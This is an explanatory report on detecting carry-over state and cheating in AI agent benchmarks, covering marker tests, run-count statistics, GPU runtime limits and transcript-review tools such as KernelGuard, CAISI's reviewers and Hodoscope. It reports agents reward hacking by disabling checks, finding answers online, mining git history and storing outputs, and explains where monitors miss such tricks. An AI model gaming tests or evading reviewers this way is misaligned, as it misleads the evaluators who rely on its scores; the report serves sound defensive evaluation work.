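A marker test places a unique string in one run and looks for it in later runs. Finding the string shows that a route exists between runs, so the test doesn't require an estimate of the average score. LatticeFlow AI's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* describes one such test for a hosted version of Anthropic's Claude, with separate checks of the agent's memory and files.

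In the memory test, a user tells the agent a secret in session A. In session B, the user asks if the agent knows it, and a second language model judges whether the reply gives any sign of the secret, even paraphrased. An agent that knows the secret but declines to repeat it could pass, and the judge could misread a reply.

The file test relies less on what the agent says. In session A, the agent writes a marker to a known location, and the test checks the tool's response to confirm that the write succeeded. Without this check, a failed write would look like perfect isolation. In session B, the agent tries to read the file, and the test searches every tool result for the marker.

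LatticeFlow AI's test looks for one file in one location. To cover more of a benchmark harness, an auditor could put a different marker in each place where state might survive: a file, a git commit, a database record, a saved model reply and a block of GPU memory. If a marker appears in the next run, the auditor can tell from its value where it came from. A program should search for the markers, since an agent might never open the right folder.

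A marker shows that information can pass between runs, but not that it has ever changed a score. For the hosted agent, an old file might be readable but irrelevant to the next task. To measure the effect on scores, the auditor has to run the benchmark many times with the route open and many times with it closed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent passes about half its tasks, and the auditor wants to detect a change of three percentage points when the order changes. If every run is independent, the approximate number needed in each condition is:

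n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the pass rate and d is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, each condition needs about 4,360 runs, or 8,720 in total. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 390 runs per condition, and a one-point difference takes about 39,200.

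Pairing by task can reduce these numbers. The auditor runs every task in both conditions and compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose an agent passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average is 50%, but the result of any one task is much easier to predict. The term p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the auditor needs about 1,570 runs per condition.

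How much pairing saves depends on how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, knowing the task wouldn't help predict the result, and pairing would save nothing.

These calculations also assume that runs within each condition are independent, which would not hold if one run affects another. To test whether run A affects run B, the auditor should restore the machine to a clean state before each pair and count only B's result. If each machine instead produces ten results with the correlation of 0.2 used in the earlier example, the design effect is 2.8, and the number of runs needed rises from 4,360 to about 12,200.

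### Measured variation between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agent scores vary across identical runs. They tested three language models with each of two agent programs at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 attempts in total.

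The standard deviation of the score across full runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which should remove random sampling. At that setting, the model Devstral-2 with one of the agent programs scored from 60.6% to 66.6%.

One full run in each condition is poor evidence of an order effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs would differ by at least three points about one time in six even with no real effect.

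Reusing the same tasks also made scores vary less between runs. With the other agent program, Devstral-2 passed 34.9% of tasks at its usual temperature. If each run had used 500 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the standard deviation of the score would have been about 2.1 points. It was 1.5, so keeping the tasks fixed removed about half the variance.

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of full benchmark runs needed in each condition, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

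n ≥ 2((1.96 + 0.84)σ / d)²

For a three-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, n is about four full runs per condition, or 2,000 attempts, which is less than half of 4,360. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, so an auditor who has to estimate it from the same few runs would need five or six. By the same formula, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per condition, and a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts.

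These figures come from one benchmark and fairly modest agents, so an auditor should first measure the variation in the system under test. The variation measured in the study may include effects of shared state. Two of the three models ran on the researchers' own servers and the third on a commercial service, and the study did not separate the effect of other requests on those servers from other sources of randomness.

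### What a null result rules out

Suppose an audit makes 4,360 independent runs in each condition and finds a difference of 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 2.6. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a real gain of two points. A useful report would give this interval as well as saying whether the difference is significant.

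Rare leaks are especially hard to detect from averages. If one run in 1,000 finds the answer left by an earlier run, a 50% score rises by only 0.05 percentage points. The same leak could decide the result on a leaderboard that keeps the fastest of hundreds of attempts. Marker tests can also miss rare leaks. If 300 independent trials find no marker, the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 1%.

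The result also applies only to the conditions the auditor tried. An agent that never reads a repository's history will score the same whether or not that history contains an earlier solution, but a later model may read it. A test with runs ten minutes apart provides little evidence about a service that applies its changes after an hour.

Runs can interfere with each other a lot without changing the average score at all. In the earlier example of an agent like Gemini-3.8-Flash that inherits another agent's work, the gains and losses would almost cancel out if the first agent had solved 65% of the tasks. Comparing the results task by task would still reveal the effect, because the second agent would pass every task that the first had solved and only one in five of the others.

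## Inspection of submissions and transcripts in bulk

Evaluators can also look for side channels by inspecting the running times, source code and transcripts they already have, without rerunning anything. A large contest or benchmark produces far more of this material than people can read, so software has to select what they should examine.

### Physical limits

The cheapest check needs only a running time. A GPU can do only so much arithmetic and move only so much data per second, so every calculation has a minimum time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works out this limit for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number:

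1. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.
2. The H100 can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
3. Reading both inputs and writing the output moves about 100 MB. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.
4. The two can overlap, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds.

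Even good kernels take longer than the limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware and no launch time. The Stanford lab suggests looking closely at any kernel that comes very near the limit or beats it.

This limit easily catches a do-nothing candidate that returns a leftover answer in 0.01 milliseconds. It also catches most stored answers. Even reading both inputs in full to recognize them can take as little as 0.02 milliseconds, so the rest of the lookup would have to take more than 0.1 milliseconds to escape the limit.

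A candidate that inherits only part of its answer can still take longer than the minimum time possible at the hardware's peak speed. Suppose an honest kernel runs at 70% of the H100's peak speed and takes 0.198 milliseconds, which puts the minimum at about 0.139. A faulty version that leaves a quarter of the output unwritten, where the right numbers are already in memory, would take about 0.149 milliseconds.

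The check also fails on small tasks. For 512 by 512 matrices, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so data movement sets the minimum possible runtime, which is only 0.47 microseconds. An empty call that takes 5 microseconds is more than ten times slower, so it passes the check even though it computes nothing.

For some tasks, nobody knows the minimum amount of arithmetic, so the analyst can estimate a minimum runtime only from the amount of data read and written. In the eigendecomposition contest, reading a batch of 640 matrices and writing their eigenvectors takes at least 0.17 milliseconds on a B200. A stored answer returned in 1.2 milliseconds would be slower than that minimum, so this check would not flag it.

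A tighter limit catches more exploits but also flags honest work. *Omokage* tested 28 models on 30 tasks and calculated limits for the GPU's ordinary cores, using each task's original number format. Of the solutions that passed, 103 beat their limits without changing the algorithm. Of these, 66 did part of the work in narrower formats on faster, specialized units, and 37 moved less data by doing several steps at a time. The researchers inspected every solution that beat its limit instead of rejecting it automatically.

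Whether a stored answer looks suspicious can depend on which minimum runtime it is compared with. On the study's B300 GPUs, the minimum for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplication is 1.83 milliseconds on the ordinary cores in FP32 and 0.06 milliseconds on the specialized units in FP16. A stored answer returned in 0.1 milliseconds therefore looks impossibly fast by the FP32 minimum but plausible by the FP16 one.

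### KernelGuard

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a 2026 system that screens entries to contests on KernelBot, a platform where people and AI agents compete to write fast GPU code. Fixed rules written by experts flag suspicious code, and deliberately loose physical limits flag impossible run times. A language model with tools then looks for other exploits, and its most confident findings become new fixed rules.

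Fixed rules take little compute and are easy for people to check, but each one covers only a trick that somebody has already recognized. The *KernelGuard* package also has a stricter setting that flags more submissions for review, and a mode that audits the rules against past manual reviews.

Over 32 days and three contests for AMD hardware, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. At the old rate, the later period would have had about 1,410 hacked submissions.

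KernelGuard may have caused some of this fall by deterring entrants from trying exploits once they knew about the checks. That would be a benefit, though it might last only until entrants found exploits that KernelGuard misses.

The rate may also have dropped because the entrants changed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent games the evaluation, its later attempts tend to use the same exploit. A few persistent agents could therefore account for many of the 4,889 cases, and the rate would have dropped when they left, even without KernelGuard.

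Undetected cases probably can't explain the whole drop. KernelGuard would have had to miss nearly nine in ten hacked submissions in the later period for the true rate to have stayed at 3.45%. If it missed half, the later rate would be 0.74%, still far below the earlier rate. But rules based on known exploits are likely to work best on submissions from the period those exploits came from, which could exaggerate the drop.

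The organizers could estimate the number of missed cases by having people read a random sample of unflagged submissions. The readers would have to check about 3,000 submissions and find no exploits to show that the rate of missed cases is probably below 0.1%. To measure deterrence, the organizers could randomly assign entrants to immediate rejection or silent recording and compare how often each group tried an exploit.

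The totals combine all types of exploit, with no separate count of those that involved carry-over state. In the closest published count, from Lin and colleagues, stored outputs accounted for about 11% of the rejected submissions. That share may not apply to KernelBot, which has different tasks and entrants.

HackDetector does a similar job for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. It gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution and the model's solution, asks several times whether the model cheated, and takes the majority answer. It flagged about 30% of attempts as reward hacks, including some that stored the results of earlier calls. Repeating the question reduces random errors, but if GPT-5 doesn't recognize a trick, all its answers are likely to be wrong.

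### CAISI's transcript-review tool

Agent transcripts are harder to screen with fixed rules because the same command can be honest in one task and cheating in another. CAISI therefore has language models read them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Staff write a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what should and should not count, plus a general category for anything else.
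2. Three models each get this list, the transcript, the score and the intended solution.
3. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 that cheating occurred, explains why and cites the relevant messages.
4. The tool averages the ratings, and an average of at least 5 counts as a detection.

Ratings of 9, 4 and 3 would therefore count, because they average 5.3.

CAISI started with model reviewers that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases the reviewers miss. It used disagreements between the models to find unclear rules. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers became much more reliable when they could see the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, especially in security challenges where the secret string can be hidden in many ways.

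People checked each reported case of successful cheating, but CAISI's tool may have missed others, so Hamin and Edelman give the results as lower bounds. Agents solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents exploit known software vulnerabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%.

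The agents found answers online, disabled checks or crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability, so none of these figures measures carry-over. To look for carry-over, CAISI could also give its reviewers a list of the files that should exist when a task starts. They could then recognize a leftover solution.

### How much transcript reviewers miss

To estimate how many cases the software misses, people also have to read transcripts it did not flag. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this for scanners built with Inspect Scout. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout as an open-source framework from UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs.

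One scanner looked for any unintended access to the answer, including through old files and git histories. The researchers ran it on 1,081 transcripts with two models, and people checked 333 of the transcripts. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to an imaginary set of 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a real case.

| Model that reads the transcripts | Real cases flagged | Clean transcripts flagged | Result for 10,000 transcripts |
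|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 70 real cases among 1,654 flags |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 42 real cases among 537 flags |
| Either model | 75% | 20% | 75 real cases among 2,055 flags |

When leaks are rare, most flags are false alarms that people still have to check. The scanners may also miss more than these rates suggest, because a case that both the scanners and the human checkers missed would count as clean. The checkers could see the scanners' reports, and Mohl and colleagues warn that people may overlook violations in long transcripts.

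Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 120 transcripts with no flags are enough to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, even if the scanner catches only half of all cases. The calculation assumes the transcripts are independent. If a leaked file affects only one machine in ten, 120 transcripts from two clean machines would contain no sign of the leak.

A good overall score can hide a weakness on some kinds of data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could identify reward hacking in 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best model ranked a random hack above a random clean example about 96% of the time. But on the two datasets of agents using tools, the share of hacks caught by four of the stronger models was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. The models were mostly small and inexpensive, and the datasets differed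 in several ways, so tool use may not explain the whole gap.

A reviewer can also see the relevant action without recognizing it as a problem. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching a repository's history for the fix. The model called this a routine step and identified the problem only after reading a report about the exploit.

Hodoscope is a tool for finding tricks in agent transcripts without a list of known ones. A language model summarizes each action, and the tool places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of runs has many more actions than the others. People then read a few actions from each highlighted area. On the coding benchmark Commit0, they found that agents were recovering deleted code from the git history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score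 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 points each.

The published scores are all consistent with a set of 16 tasks. If so, a fall of 12.5 points would be two tasks, which could happen by chance for a single model. The larger fall and the copied code are stronger evidence. Hodoscope's main weakness is that an exploit used equally often in every group would not stand out.

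### Agents that attack and repair the harness

Reading past submissions reveals only exploits that somebody has already tried. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes a way to find untried ones with three language-model agents. One tries to pass a task without solving it, another changes the grader to reject the exploit, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the repaired grader still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the first agent fails to find an exploit or reaches a limit. Repairs to shared parts of a harness can also apply to other tasks.

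The researchers first had three strong models look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks from five sets. The models found working exploits in 323 of them, or 16%. They had instructions to cheat, so this figure measures how many tasks were vulnerable, not how often agents would cheat on their own.

They then tested repaired graders with stronger models than the one that had made the repairs:

| Benchmark and attack | Success before | Success after |
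|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

The zeros for KernelBench are less conclusive than they look. The researchers generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against each version of the grader, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a speedup of at least 12, so a candidate that saved half its work by inheriting part of an answer would not count. The attacker used during the repairs was also still finding new exploits after 14 rounds.

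Repairs can also make a grader too strict. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by testing repairs with the reference implementation instead of an honest agent. The final grader rejected every honest solution because it blocked a standard way of loading GPU code. They had to relax two defenses before it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's. One of these defenses ran each trial in a separate process, which protected against carry-over but also broke some legitimate programs. On Terminal Bench, where an honest agent tested each repair, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

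### What code and transcripts leave out

Reading a candidate's source code may not reveal whether it benefits from an earlier run. Many good kernels allocate memory without clearing it and then write every position. If a kernel skips some positions, its result depends on what the harness ran before and which block the allocator returns, neither of which is in the submitted file.

The reviewer's instructions also affect which submissions are caught. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses two language models to judge whether a kernel performs every operation in the reference and is correct for any input, and lets them answer that they are uncertain. A candidate that stores its answers and reuses one only when the full contents of the inputs match could satisfy both conditions, because it does all the work the first time it sees an input and always returns the right result.

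Compiled extensions are harder to review because the source may contain only a call to a function in a binary file, and that function can keep answers between calls. *KernelGenBench* (2026) supplements its code scan with profiling, but only on NVIDIA hardware, because the other platforms lack equivalent tools. A profiler could show that a call launched no GPU work, but not necessarily where the answer came from.

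Running the code can show whether some suspected bugs are real. In *Omokage*, one language model reads each solution for bugs, and a separate agent then tries to reproduce them by running the unmodified program. The researchers failed 28 solutions that had passed the automatic tests but had bugs this process could reproduce. They noted but did not penalize some bugs that appear only under special conditions, such as when another kernel is using the same GPU. A bug that depends on state left over from an earlier run could go unnoticed if the reviewer always starts from a clean environment.

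Transcripts have a similar gap. Mohl and colleagues left out checks that require comparing the state of an outside resource, because a scanner can't find a fault that never appears in the transcript. For example, two agents might run the same build command and get the same output, but one waits 400 seconds and the other 40 because an earlier run left compiled files in a cache. The two transcripts are identical unless they include timestamps, and even then a reviewer can see that one build was faster but not why.

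Evaluators who read transcripts one at a time can also miss a connection between runs. One agent may save its work in a shared folder, and another may later open it while looking for documentation. Neither action looks suspicious on its own. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to confirm that their logs contain everything needed to answer a question before analyzing them. To detect carry-over between runs, the logs would need to include which machine each run used and when it started.

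With those details, an analyst could use Zhong and colleagues' method to compare the first run on each machine with later ones. If only the later runs open a particular folder, that folder may contain something from an earlier run. A warm cache might not change the agent's actions, so finding one would still require comparing runs on fresh and reused machines.
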